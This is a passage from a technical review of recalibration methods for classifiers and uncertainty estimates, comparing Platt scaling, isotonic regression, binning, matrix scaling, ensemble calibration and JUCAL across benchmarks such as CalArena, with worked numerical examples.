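Most of these guarantees concern averages over all the cases that receive the same output, or over all cases. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example with two equally common groups of patients. The classifier predicts disease 1 for the first group and disease 2 for the second, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is correct for 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, because its average accuracy is 60%, but is 0.4 too high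 for the first group and 0.4 too low for the second.

A 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average accuracy nearly equalled average confidence. But only about 20% of these predictions were correct when the network predicted one class, compared with about 90% when it predicted another.

A separate correction for each predicted class fixes this but multiplies the amount of data needed. With ten bins and a tolerance of 0.1, each class would need about 2,900 calibration cases under the bound, or 29,000 in total for ten classes. Correcting separately for other subgroups, such as patients of one hospital or age group, raises the requirement in the same way and also requires choosing the groups beforehand.

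In the limiting case, no two patients have the same record, so each group contains one patient and each record has one label. The two-worlds argument then applies to records as it did to outputs. Without further assumptions, no amount of held-out data can yield a short interval that reliably contains an individual patient's true probability.

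## Benchmarks that compare recalibration methods

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to show which correction works best with, say, 1,000 held-out cases. In benchmarks, researchers compare corrections more directly by fitting many of them to the predictions of real models and measuring the results on test data.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the calibration set grows

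Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on boosted decision trees for eight yes-or-no problems. They repeatedly doubled the size of the calibration set, from 32 to 8,192 cases, and ran ten trials for each problem. Recalibration lowered the average squared error even with very small calibration sets. With fewer than about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression, which has more freedom to fit chance patterns.

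The crossover would probably come at a different calibration set size for other models. Isotonic regression has the larger sampling error, but that error keeps shrinking as the calibration set grows. The error of Platt scaling levels off at a value that depends on how far the true curve is from a logistic one. Isotonic regression therefore overtakes Platt scaling early if the logistic curve fits badly, and never if it fits perfectly. Boosting distorts probabilities in an S-shape, which suits Platt scaling and probably delays the crossover.

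*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) presents a method for estimating a classifier's performance on rare categories from only tens of labels. The method worked better with isotonic regression than with Platt scaling, contrary to the usual advice for small samples. However, the comparison measured the accuracy of the performance estimates, not calibration.

Some evidence that includes neural networks comes from Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*. They grouped 104 two-class tabular datasets by the number of calibration cases and compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling on logits and a new method, quadratic scaling. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt's formula:

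$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = cz^2 + az + b$$

The three methods did about equally well with few calibration cases, and quadratic scaling did best with more. A squared term makes the probability change direction at some score, a drawback it shares with the Gaussian approach that Platt rejected. But if the term's coefficient $c$ is small, the turning point can lie beyond any score that occurs in practice.

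Each group contained different datasets, and only two of the seven models were neural networks, so this comparison does not show how recalibration of a deep network changes with the amount of calibration data. A direct test would fit the corrections for one network on increasingly large subsets of its calibration cases.

### How CalArena compares methods

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues assembled 1,791 pairs of a dataset and a trained model, all but 41 of which involve tabular data. The classical tabular models are mostly tree ensembles, along with logistic regression and two neural networks. The other tabular models are 11 recent neural models, many pretrained on large collections of tables. The vision models range from LeNet to vision transformers.

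The predictions for the classical tabular models come from TabRepo, a public repository that sets aside a tenth of each dataset for testing and uses eight-fold cross-fitting on the rest. CalArena pools all the held-out predictions to fit the corrections, so every case outside the test set serves as a calibration case. Someone who trains a large network once and holds out 10% of the data would have a much smaller calibration set, so these results probably favour flexible corrections.

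TabRepo also used the held-out predictions to decide when to stop training most of the models, and the benchmark used them to choose each model's settings. Reusing predictions this way tends to make corrections slightly too weak. In the structured-scaling paper, Berta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting but note that the corrections still improved test results.

CalArena compares recalibration methods by how much they improve the test-set Brier score. A method's win rate is the share of competitors, including the uncorrected model, that it beats on a given pair, averaged over all pairs. Because the win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, the benchmark also reports the average improvement.

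### Where recalibration helps

The table gives average improvements for two-class problems, multiplied by 100. Negative numbers mean the correction made the predictions worse. Beta calibration is a variant of Platt scaling that fits separate slopes for $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$.

| Method | Classical tabular models | Newer tabular models | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
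| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Piecewise-linear isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 |
| Scaling, then binning | −0.32 | −0.25 | 2.84 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

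On the vision tasks, all 19 corrections lowered the average Brier score. For classical tabular models, even the best average gain was small and uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.75. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.0, more than five times the average gain. Recalibration therefore helped a lot on a few datasets and did little on most. The uncorrected model did better than about half of the corrected ones.

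Average gains were no larger for newer tabular models, but they were more consistent. Quadratic scaling, beta calibration and a spline method each had a win rate above 0.7, compared with below 0.5 for the uncorrected model.

The contrast is similar for problems with more than two classes. The next table includes structured matrix scaling, a regularised form of matrix scaling described below.

| Method | Classical tabular models | Newer tabular models | Vision, up to 200 classes | ImageNet |
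|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | not tested |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | not tested |
| Isotonic regression | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
| Piecewise-linear isotonic regression | 0.51 | 0.00 | 4.08 | −0.99 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 |

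On the smaller vision tasks, 17 of 19 recalibration methods improved the average score. On ImageNet, only four of the nine methods tested did. The best was ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the original prediction, the temperature-scaled prediction and a uniform distribution, using fitted weights. Its gain was 0.42, compared with 0.32 for ordinary temperature scaling.

The large gains on vision tasks partly reflect the choice of networks. Many of the predictions come from older networks such as ResNets and DenseNets, which other experiments had already found to be very overconfident. A better-calibrated network leaves less error to remove, as the results for newer tabular models on multiclass tasks suggest. No method improved these models' average score by more than 0.03, and most made it slightly worse.

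Comparing the two versions of Platt scaling confirms that the input matters. Both fit two parameters, but the gain was roughly two to five times as large with the logit as input.

The implementation of a recalibration method can matter as much as the choice of method. Guo and colleagues' published code for temperature scaling raised the Brier score by an average of 0.0112 when Berta and colleagues tested it in 1,365 multiclass experiments. Two other implementations lowered the score by 0.0024. The original code had failed to converge, and its developers have since fixed it.

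### Smooth curves and step functions

Centred isotonic regression, the piecewise-linear version of isotonic regression, finds the same blocks as the ordinary version, then places each block's frequency at the block's average score and draws straight lines between these points. In the eight-case example from the section on fitting methods, two neighbouring blocks have frequencies of 0.5 and 0.67. A new score halfway between their centres gets a probability of 0.58, while ordinary isotonic regression would give it either 0.5 or 0.67.

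Piecewise-linear isotonic regression keeps most distinct scores distinct, so it loses less refinement than ordinary isotonic regression. It had the better average Brier score in five of CalArena's seven groups. Ordinary isotonic regression scored slightly better in the two smaller vision groups, so the evidence that smoothness helps is weaker there. Both versions can still output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and both made the average log loss worse in all seven groups.

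Histogram binning loses much more refinement, especially when the bins contain equal numbers of cases. Suppose a model is already calibrated and the highest tenth of its scores are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9. Putting these scores in one bin and replacing them all with 0.6 keeps the model calibrated but adds their variance, $0.6^2/12 = 0.03$, to the Brier score for those cases. This raises the average over all cases by 0.003, or 0.3 in the units of the tables, which is about as much as the best corrections gained for classical tabular models.

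With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by 74 percentage points. CalArena fits a separate correction for each class, with ten bins. A class makes up about 0.1% of the images, but its top bin contains 10% of them. Even if that bin contains every image of the class, only 1% of the images in it belong to the class, so a nearly certain prediction becomes a probability of about 0.01. An average image also falls into the top bin for about 100 classes, which then have almost the same probability.

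### Flexible corrections with a suitable penalty

Ordinary matrix scaling, which has $K(K+1)$ parameters for $K$ classes, worsened the average Brier score in all three groups where CalArena tested it, but its average win rate was close to that of temperature scaling. This can happen when a method wins narrowly on many datasets and fails badly on a few. Mattei and Loureiro note that careful regularisation can make matrix scaling competitive with temperature scaling.

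Structured matrix scaling has the same number of parameters and the highest average win rate in CalArena's multiclass comparison. It first applies temperature scaling and then computes $Wz + b$, where $W$ has the entries $1 + v_k$ on its diagonal and $M_{jk}$ elsewhere. The fit minimises the log loss plus a penalty:

$$\frac{K}{n}\bigl(\|b\|^2 + \|v\|^2\bigr) + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\|M\|^2$$

With 5,000 calibration cases and 100 classes, the weight on the off-diagonal entries is 1.98 and the weight on the others is 0.02. With three classes, the weights are 0.0012 and 0.0006. When there are few data and many classes, the penalty keeps $W$ close to the identity matrix, so the correction barely changes the result of temperature scaling. With more data or fewer classes, the correction can move further from temperature scaling.

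On CIFAR-100, ordinary matrix scaling raised the log loss of the 110-layer ResNet by 35, while structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608 and temperature scaling lowered it by 0.602. Temperature scaling achieved 94 to 99% of structured matrix scaling's reduction across four deep networks on that dataset, but only about half for the 5-layer LeNet. The difference between the two methods is larger in CalArena's vision average than in the four deep networks, but that average covers more datasets and uses the Brier score.

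Berta and colleagues tuned the penalty weights on 33 of TabRepo's 65 multiclass datasets, but kept the simple weights above because the tuned ones did no better on the other 32. The researchers who developed the method also led the benchmark, and had used part of its data in earlier experiments. On the newer tabular models, which provide a fresher test, structured matrix scaling improved the average score by only 0.02, with an interval that includes zero.

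Spline calibration fits a flexible curve and penalises sharp bends. It ranked fourth by average win rate in both the two-class and multiclass comparisons, which is further evidence that a penalty matters more than the number of parameters. General-purpose boosted trees usually did worse when used for recalibration. Limiting their depth improved them, as did requiring the corrected probability to rise with the original one.

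Methods that correct one class at a time, such as splines, are competitive only when there are few classes. On tabular data, spline calibration beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on three-class datasets, but this advantage disappeared as the comparison included datasets with more classes.

### Why methods with guarantees rank low

Histogram binning has the strongest guarantees of any correction that outputs a single probability, because it needs no assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. Yet its equal-count version had the worst average Brier score in five of CalArena's seven groups, even though binning methods had the best ECE in four. On classical two-class tabular models, equal-count binning had the best ECE of all 20 entries and the worst Brier score.

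The theorems and the benchmark are consistent because the guarantees limit the calibration term of the Brier score, while the benchmark measures the calibration and refinement terms together. On ImageNet, equal-count binning lowered the ECE by 2.8 percentage points even though it removed most of the network's accuracy. Its outputs were also very low, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was small.

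The choice of metric also explains why some older results look different. Guo and colleagues, who compared methods mainly by ECE, found that histogram binning typically beat isotonic regression and that temperature scaling beat every other method on their vision tasks. In CalArena, isotonic regression had a better average Brier score than both versions of histogram binning in all seven groups. Temperature scaling ranked fourth by ECE on CalArena's smaller multiclass vision tasks, but eighth by Brier score. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found that the number of bins strongly affected how networks ranked by ECE after temperature scaling.

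The loss of refinement may be acceptable to users who must guarantee that about 80% of the cases labelled "80%" will turn out true, whatever the data distribution. A smooth curve would usually be better for choosing treatments for individual patients. The benchmark results suggest that the erratic jumps behind the impossibility theorem are not a major problem in ordinary datasets.

### A second benchmark with a different winner

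Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers and 30 two-class tabular datasets from TabArena, the collection that CalArena uses for its newer tabular models. Venn-Abers prediction lowered log loss most, by 14.2% on average, followed by beta calibration (13.7%) and Platt scaling (9.8%). Isotonic regression raised log loss slightly, and Pearsonify raised it markedly.

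Both benchmarks rank beta calibration highly, but they disagree about Venn-Abers prediction, which was only ninth by average Brier improvement on CalArena's newer tabular models. One reason is the metric, since log loss most heavily penalises confident mistakes, which Venn-Abers prediction avoids. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Venn-Abers prediction had fewer extreme failures than beta calibration, although beta calibration improved log loss more often (67% of cases against 63%). Venn-Abers prediction was only just ahead by Brier score, which it reduced by 4.1% on average, compared with 3.9% for beta calibration.

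The benchmarks also differ in the models they test. Manokhin and Grønhaug included untuned simple classifiers, such as naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, and one that always predicts the base rate. CalArena's newer tabular models are all strong and tuned, so they leave less room for improvement. CalArena's models were badly calibrated on two-class vision tasks, and there Venn-Abers prediction had the largest average improvement in both log loss and Brier score. This suggests that it is most useful when the original probabilities are poor.

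Platt scaling improved the log loss in only half of the cases, likely because the software received probabilities instead of logits. Beta calibration includes Platt scaling on logits as a special case, and in CalArena the two performed almost equally well.

Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that several strong models, including CatBoost and TabICL, had a lower log loss without recalibration than with it. However, they took the calibration cases out of the training data, so each recalibrated model had learned from fewer cases than its uncalibrated counterpart. As they point out, the comparison therefore combines the effect of recalibration with the effect of having less training data. CalArena applies every recalibration method to the same trained model, so it measures the effect of recalibration alone. The combined effect matters to someone deciding whether to hold out data at all, while CalArena's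 measure matters more to someone who already has a calibration set.

Yet another method did best in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), which tested five classifiers on a single dataset of telephone company customer records, with 15 random seeds. Isotonic regression was best for four of the classifiers, while temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with extra weight on the rarer class. This weighting has the same effect as training on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients in the earlier hospital example, so correcting it requires a shift, which temperature scaling cannot apply.

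### Limits of fixed settings and same-source data

CalArena runs each recalibration method with fixed settings, such as ten bins for histogram binning. More bins would lose less refinement on large calibration sets, so the benchmark may understate how well binning can perform. Structured matrix scaling, by contrast, uses a penalty that adapts to the number of cases and classes, so part of the method's advantage may come from better default settings.

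A method's win rate also depends on which other methods are in the benchmark. CalArena includes several binning methods, and adding more weak methods would raise the win rates of smooth methods without making them more accurate.

There is less independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests. The 832 pairs for classical two-class models come from only 104 datasets, and quirks in a dataset's labels affect all eight models trained on it. There is even less evidence for deep networks, with 41 vision pairs and no language models.

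Both benchmarks draw their calibration and test cases from the same source. This favors flexible corrections that fit the calibration data closely, but such a fit could make calibration worse if the errors in later data follow a different pattern. The rankings therefore cannot show which correction would work best at a new hospital or after the patient population changes.

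## Experiments that recalibrate ensembles and Bayesian networks

Platt scaling and similar methods correct one set of class probabilities per input, but Bayesian networks and deep ensembles output a whole predictive distribution or several competing predictions. Researchers can use held-out labels to correct the overall level of uncertainty in these outputs and to test whether disagreement between ensemble members predicts errors. With only one label per input, however, they cannot determine how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

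### Intervals that contain too few outcomes

In regression, a Bayesian network predicts a number and an interval that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) trained a Bayesian network to forecast daily sales of a grocery item, but its 90% intervals missed most of the outcomes.

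They define calibration through the predicted cumulative probability $F_X(y)$, which is the probability that the outcome is at most $y$. A network is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(F_X(Y) \le p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

For example, 95% of outcomes should fall below their predicted 95th percentiles. The repair has three steps:

1. For each held-out case, compute the cumulative probability that the network gave to the actual outcome.
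2. For each level $p$, find the share of held-out cases where this number is at most $p$, and fit a non-decreasing function $R$ to these shares by isotonic regression.
3. For a new case, replace every predicted cumulative probability $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$.

If only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fall below their predicted 95th percentiles, then $R(0.95) = 0.80$, and the old 95th percentile becomes the new 80th.

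The observed shares already rise with $p$ here, so isotonic regression pools nothing and $R$ reproduces them. A classical inequality for observed shares therefore applies. With about 1,150 held-out cases, $R$ has a 95% probability of being within 0.04 of the truth at every level simultaneously. Histogram binning with 15 bins needed about 30,000 cases for a similar guarantee. Interval recalibration needs far fewer because it controls only an average over all inputs, while binning controls the error separately for each output.

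Kuleshov and colleagues tested the repair on eight small public datasets with 194 to 8,192 cases each. Their calibration error adds up the squared gaps between stated and observed shares over several levels. Averaged over the eight datasets, the results were:

| Method | Before recalibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (MC-Dropout) | 0.125 | 0.030 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.077 | 0.036 |
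| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.126 | not tested |
| Dropout with a learned rate | 0.146 | not tested |

If the sum covers ten levels, the Bayesian network's typical gap fell from about 11 percentage points to between 5 and 6. Recalibration helped this network on all eight datasets, but it made linear regression slightly worse on two. The recalibrated network beat the ensemble on every dataset, although the ensemble might have improved just as much with recalibration.

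Kuleshov and colleagues advise using a separate calibration set, yet they fitted $R$ on the training data and saw no significant overfitting. Their networks for these datasets were small and trained with a dropout rate of 0.5, which makes memorising difficult. Recalibrating on training data would work less well for a network that fits that data more closely. Suppose the network's predicted standard deviation of 1 is right for new cases, but its errors on training cases have a standard deviation of 0.5. Recalibrating on the training cases would shrink the 90% interval from ±1.64 to ±0.82, which contains 59% of new outcomes.

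They also simulated a shop that used the sales forecasts to decide how much to order. Profits were $61,690 with the recalibrated network and $60,894 with a deep ensemble, a difference of 1.3%. They did not report the profit from the same network before recalibration, so the simulation does not isolate the benefit of recalibration.

### Random uncertainty can pass the interval test

A forecast can satisfy this definition even if its stated uncertainty has nothing to do with its errors. Suppose every error has a standard deviation of 1, but a network assigns a standard deviation of 1 to a random half of the cases and 3 to the rest. Recalibration gives 90% intervals of ±1.28 for the first half and ±3.85 for the second, so a self-driving car that braked only when the interval was wide would brake at random. Yet the intervals contain 80% of the outcomes in the first half and almost 100% in the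 second, so the overall share is exactly 90%.

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proved that a forecast can pass this calibration test without recalibration even if its widths are unrelated to the outcomes. In their example, outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and each forecast is a Cauchy distribution centered at zero whose width is the absolute value of an independent standard normal number. Each outcome divided by its forecast width then follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so exactly the right share of outcomes falls below every predicted percentile.

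They confirmed the problem in a simulation with random standard deviations between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 cases, the forecasts passed the interval test almost perfectly, but their widths were still unrelated to the true noise.

Their alternative requires the stated variance to match the squared error separately at each value:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2 \mid \sigma^2(X) = s^2\bigr] = s^2 \quad \text{for every } s^2$$

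where $\mu$ is the predicted mean and $\sigma^2$ the predicted variance. The random forecaster fails, because its errors are the same size whether the stated standard deviation is 1 or 3. To measure the failure, Levi and colleagues sort cases into bins by stated standard deviation and compute the average relative gap between the stated and actual error. A network that states the same correct average for every case still passes, so they also report how much the stated values vary.

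Their own correction multiplies every standard deviation by one number, fitted on held-out log loss. For Gaussian predictions, the square of the best number is the average of $(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. They compared it with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues on an object detector, which draws boxes around cars and pedestrians in road scenes. About 6,000 images served for recalibration and 1,500 for evaluation. The table gives the average relative gap:

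| Predicted quantity | Uncorrected | One number | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The objection therefore applies more to the interval test than to the recalibration. The detector's uncertainty estimates already rose with its actual errors, and both methods corrected the scale of those estimates. Neither method can make random uncertainty estimates informative, because each applies the same correction to every input.

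A proper score also penalises intervals that are too wide to be informative. The 2021 paper *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* evaluates recalibrated Bayesian networks and deep ensembles by the check score, a proper score for predicted percentiles.

### Average the members first, then calibrate

In classification, the order of operations matters for an ensemble, because averaging calibrated predictions generally makes them underconfident. Suppose half of all patients are sick, and two networks examine different parts of each scan. Each network outputs 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated, and their mistakes are independent. When both output 0.8, the average is 0.8, but by Bayes' rule the probability of disease is

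$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

When they disagree, the average of 0.5 is right.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a general version for two classes. They define a score that is zero for calibrated predictions and negative for underconfident ones:

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

For an ensemble with members $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, their identity amounts to

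$$D(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D(p_m) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_m(p_m)\bigr]$$

The last term is twice the average variance between members, which the variance split uses as the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Averaging therefore improves calibration if the members are overconfident by about the amount that averaging corrects, and worsens it if they are already calibrated.

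Their results on CIFAR-100, with 50,000 images for training and validation, show both effects:

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of the uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the corrected networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
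| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating each member before averaging made the ensemble worse than leaving the members uncalibrated. Calibrating after averaging gave the best log loss, but most of the improvement came from averaging, and temperature scaling reduced the loss by only a further 0.012.

The correction mattered more when data were scarce. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on 950 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Fitting a temperature on 50 more images lowered the ensemble's ECE from 13.9% to 3.3% on average. The lower figure had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across different sets of 50 images, so the result from any single set this small is unreliable.

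In all these experiments, the best temperature was below 1, so applying it raised confidence. Requiring $T \ge 1$, a safeguard that suits a single overconfident network, would have blocked these corrections. Fitting the temperature on the training images failed here, as it does for single networks.

Networks that average over dropout masks have the same problem. On CIFAR-100 with mixup, the ECE of MC-Dropout rose from 4.9% for individual models to 9.1% for their average. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes, from separate theory and tests on CIFAR-100, that the ensemble's prediction needs its own correction even if every member is calibrated.

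### Separate corrections for confidence and disagreement

When a temperature is applied after averaging an ensemble's outputs, the correction depends only on the average. If an ensemble's two members both output 0.80 for one input, but output 0.99 and 0.61 for another, both averages are 0.80 and receive the same correction. But the disagreement on the second input may indicate higher epistemic uncertainty.

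Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use held-out labels to decide how much weight this disagreement deserves. Their method, short for Joint Uncertainty Calibration, fits two constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Divide every member's logits by $c_1$, as in temperature scaling.
2. Average the resulting logits over the members.
3. Multiply each member's distance from that average by $c_2$.
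4. Apply the softmax to each member's new logits and average the probabilities.

With $f_m$ for the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ for their average, the prediction is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}\right)$$

A grid search tests many pairs of constants, selects the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data, and then tests a finer grid around it. This requires only the ensemble members' outputs, so there is no need to retrain the networks or inspect their internals.

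For the input with members at 0.99 and 0.61, the logit differences between the two classes are 4.60 and 0.45. Their average is 2.52, and each lies 2.07 away from it. Doubling these distances gives logit differences of 6.67 and −1.63, which correspond to probabilities of 0.999 and 0.16, with an average of 0.58. For the other input, the distances are zero, so doubling them changes nothing.

| Correction | Members at 0.80 and 0.80 | Members at 0.99 and 0.61 |
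|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average first, then $T = 2$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 2$ | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| $c_1 = 0.8$, $c_2 = 2$ | 0.85 | 0.56 |

In the last row, the two constants raise confidence where the members agree and lower it where they disagree, which a single temperature applied after averaging cannot do.

JUCAL helps only if disagreement among the ensemble's members predicts errors better than their average prediction does alone. Hoarau proved that in an epistemically calibrated model, disagreement adds no such information. The average then has the lowest expected log loss of any prediction computed from the members' outputs, so JUCAL could not improve on it. A large gain from JUCAL would therefore indicate that the original ensemble was not epistemically calibrated.

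### Results on text and images

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on existing predictions from fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. These models are far smaller than today's leading ones. There were six text classification tasks, each with a full training set and a version with 10% of the data. For each task, an algorithm built an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever model most improved the validation loss. The table gives the test log loss with full training sets:

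| Task | One temperature, 50 members | JUCAL, 50 members | JUCAL, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| News | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.148 |
| SST-2 | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| SetFit | 0.531 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.477 |
| IMDB | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.101 |

With 50 members, JUCAL lowered the loss on all six tasks, by 2% to 13%. With the smaller training sets, it lowered the loss on four tasks, tied on Tweet and did very slightly worse on IMDB.

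Heiss and colleagues also argue that a five-member ensemble calibrated with JUCAL can replace a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, at about a tenth of the computation per prediction. The smaller ensemble had lower log loss on four of the six tasks with full training data, but on only one of the six with less. It can therefore save computation without raising log loss on some tasks, but users would need to check whether it does so on theirs.

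JUCAL can also change which inputs rank as most uncertain. With a 50-member ensemble on SetFit, the average size of prediction sets that contain the right class 99% of the time fell from 2.65 classes to 2.23.

For images, Heiss and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, with ten random splits of each. Across the text and image experiments, JUCAL often did significantly better than the alternatives and almost never significantly worse.

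These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of the second constant, because JUCAL also applies its temperature before averaging. That order alone makes the result depend on disagreement among members. With $T = 2$ applied to each member, the two inputs in the example would move from 0.80 to 0.67 and 0.73. In the text experiments, calibrating members before averaging also improved the ranking of predictions and shrank the prediction sets. Fitting only $c_1$, with $c_2$ fixed at 1, would show how much the second constant adds.

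A stated limitation is that the calibration sets were "rather large". By the approximation in the section on held-out data, each extra fitted parameter raises the expected log loss by about $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of held-out cases. That is 0.005 for 100 cases, slightly more than JUCAL gained on DBpedia or SST-2, and a negligible 0.0001 for 5,000. The held-out set also needs enough inputs on which the ensemble members disagree, because the others provide almost no information about $c_2$.

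The calibration cases had already served to select the ensemble members, which may have pulled the fitted constants towards 1.

### Why one label per input cannot certify the split

Heiss and colleagues describe $c_1$ as mainly correcting aleatoric uncertainty and $c_2$ as mainly correcting epistemic uncertainty. In support, they found that when the training data grew tenfold, the epistemic estimate of the 50-member ensembles fell on all six text tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent decline. This tests only whether the estimates change in the expected direction, not whether their size is correct.

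The held-out labels cannot check the size, because log loss depends only on the averaged prediction. Take a large group of X-rays for which the corrected members output 0.999 and 0.16, and suppose that 58% of these patients need a cast. The variance split gives 0.07 of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.17 of epistemic uncertainty. As in the earlier X-ray example, ambiguous scans and a mixture of clear ones fit the same labels:

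| | Every scan has a true probability of 0.58 | 58% of scans clearly need a cast, the rest clearly do not |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 58% "cast" | 58% "cast" |
| True aleatoric variance | 0.24 | 0 |
| Variance of true probabilities within the group | 0 | 0.24 |
| Two independent labels disagree | 49% of the time | never |

Any method fitted on single labels would produce the same constants and the same split in both situations, and the split would be wrong in both. JUCAL also cannot create disagreement where there is none, because $c_2$ has no effect when all members make the same error and output identical logits.

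### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues set a standard for the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, called higher-order calibration. A model meets it if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. For the X-rays in the table, the model should put all its weight on 0.58 if every X-ray has that true probability, and divide it between 0 and 1 if each true probability is either 0 or 1. They proved that such a model's aleatoric estimate equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the inputs that receive the same distribution. The epistemic estimate then measures how much the true probabilities vary among those inputs.

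"Epistemic" here refers to differences between inputs that the model fails to tell apart, so it depends on how finely the model groups them. This differs from the use of the term for the spread across retrained networks.

An ordinary classifier can meet an approximate version of the standard after training, given a calibration set with $k$ independent labels per input:

1. Group the calibration inputs by the classifier's prediction.
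2. For each input, compute the share of its $k$ labels in each class.
3. For a new input, output the whole collection of shares found in its group as the second-order distribution.

Suppose each scan in a group of 1,000 has two labels, and 400 scans have two "cast" labels, 400 have none and 200 have one. The average probability of a "cast" label is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Two independent labels disagree with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$, so the aleatoric part is half the disagreement rate, or 0.10. The remaining 0.15 is epistemic.

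The raw shares would overstate the spread, because two labels can only give a share of 0, 0.5 or 1. The raw shares have a variance of 0.20 here, and calculating the spread from the disagreement rate instead removes the excess. Two labels are enough for the variance split in two-class problems, but the entropy split needs more labels.

The number of labels needed rises quickly with the number of classes. Ahdritz and colleagues give a bound on the number of calibration inputs per group. For an error of 0.1 with 95% probability, the bound is about 1,000 inputs with two classes and two labels per input, and about 8,200 with ten classes. With ten classes and five labels per input, it is about 280,000. The bound holds for every distribution, so fewer inputs may suffice in practice.

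They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet on 45,000 images with one label each, then used half of the relabelled images for calibration and the rest for testing. They sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, which left an average of only 50 calibration images per group. The error in the aleatoric estimate still fell as they used more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped.

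Inspecting the images also supported the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Those with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to aleatoric were mostly unusual views and close crops that people recognised easily, so a better network could learn to classify them. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too.

Repeated labels can come from crowdsourcing or from a large network that labels each input many times to train a small one. The labels must be independent. If two doctors share a mistaken habit, they will agree on ambiguous scans, and the procedure will count some of the aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic.

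## Studies of recalibration when the data change

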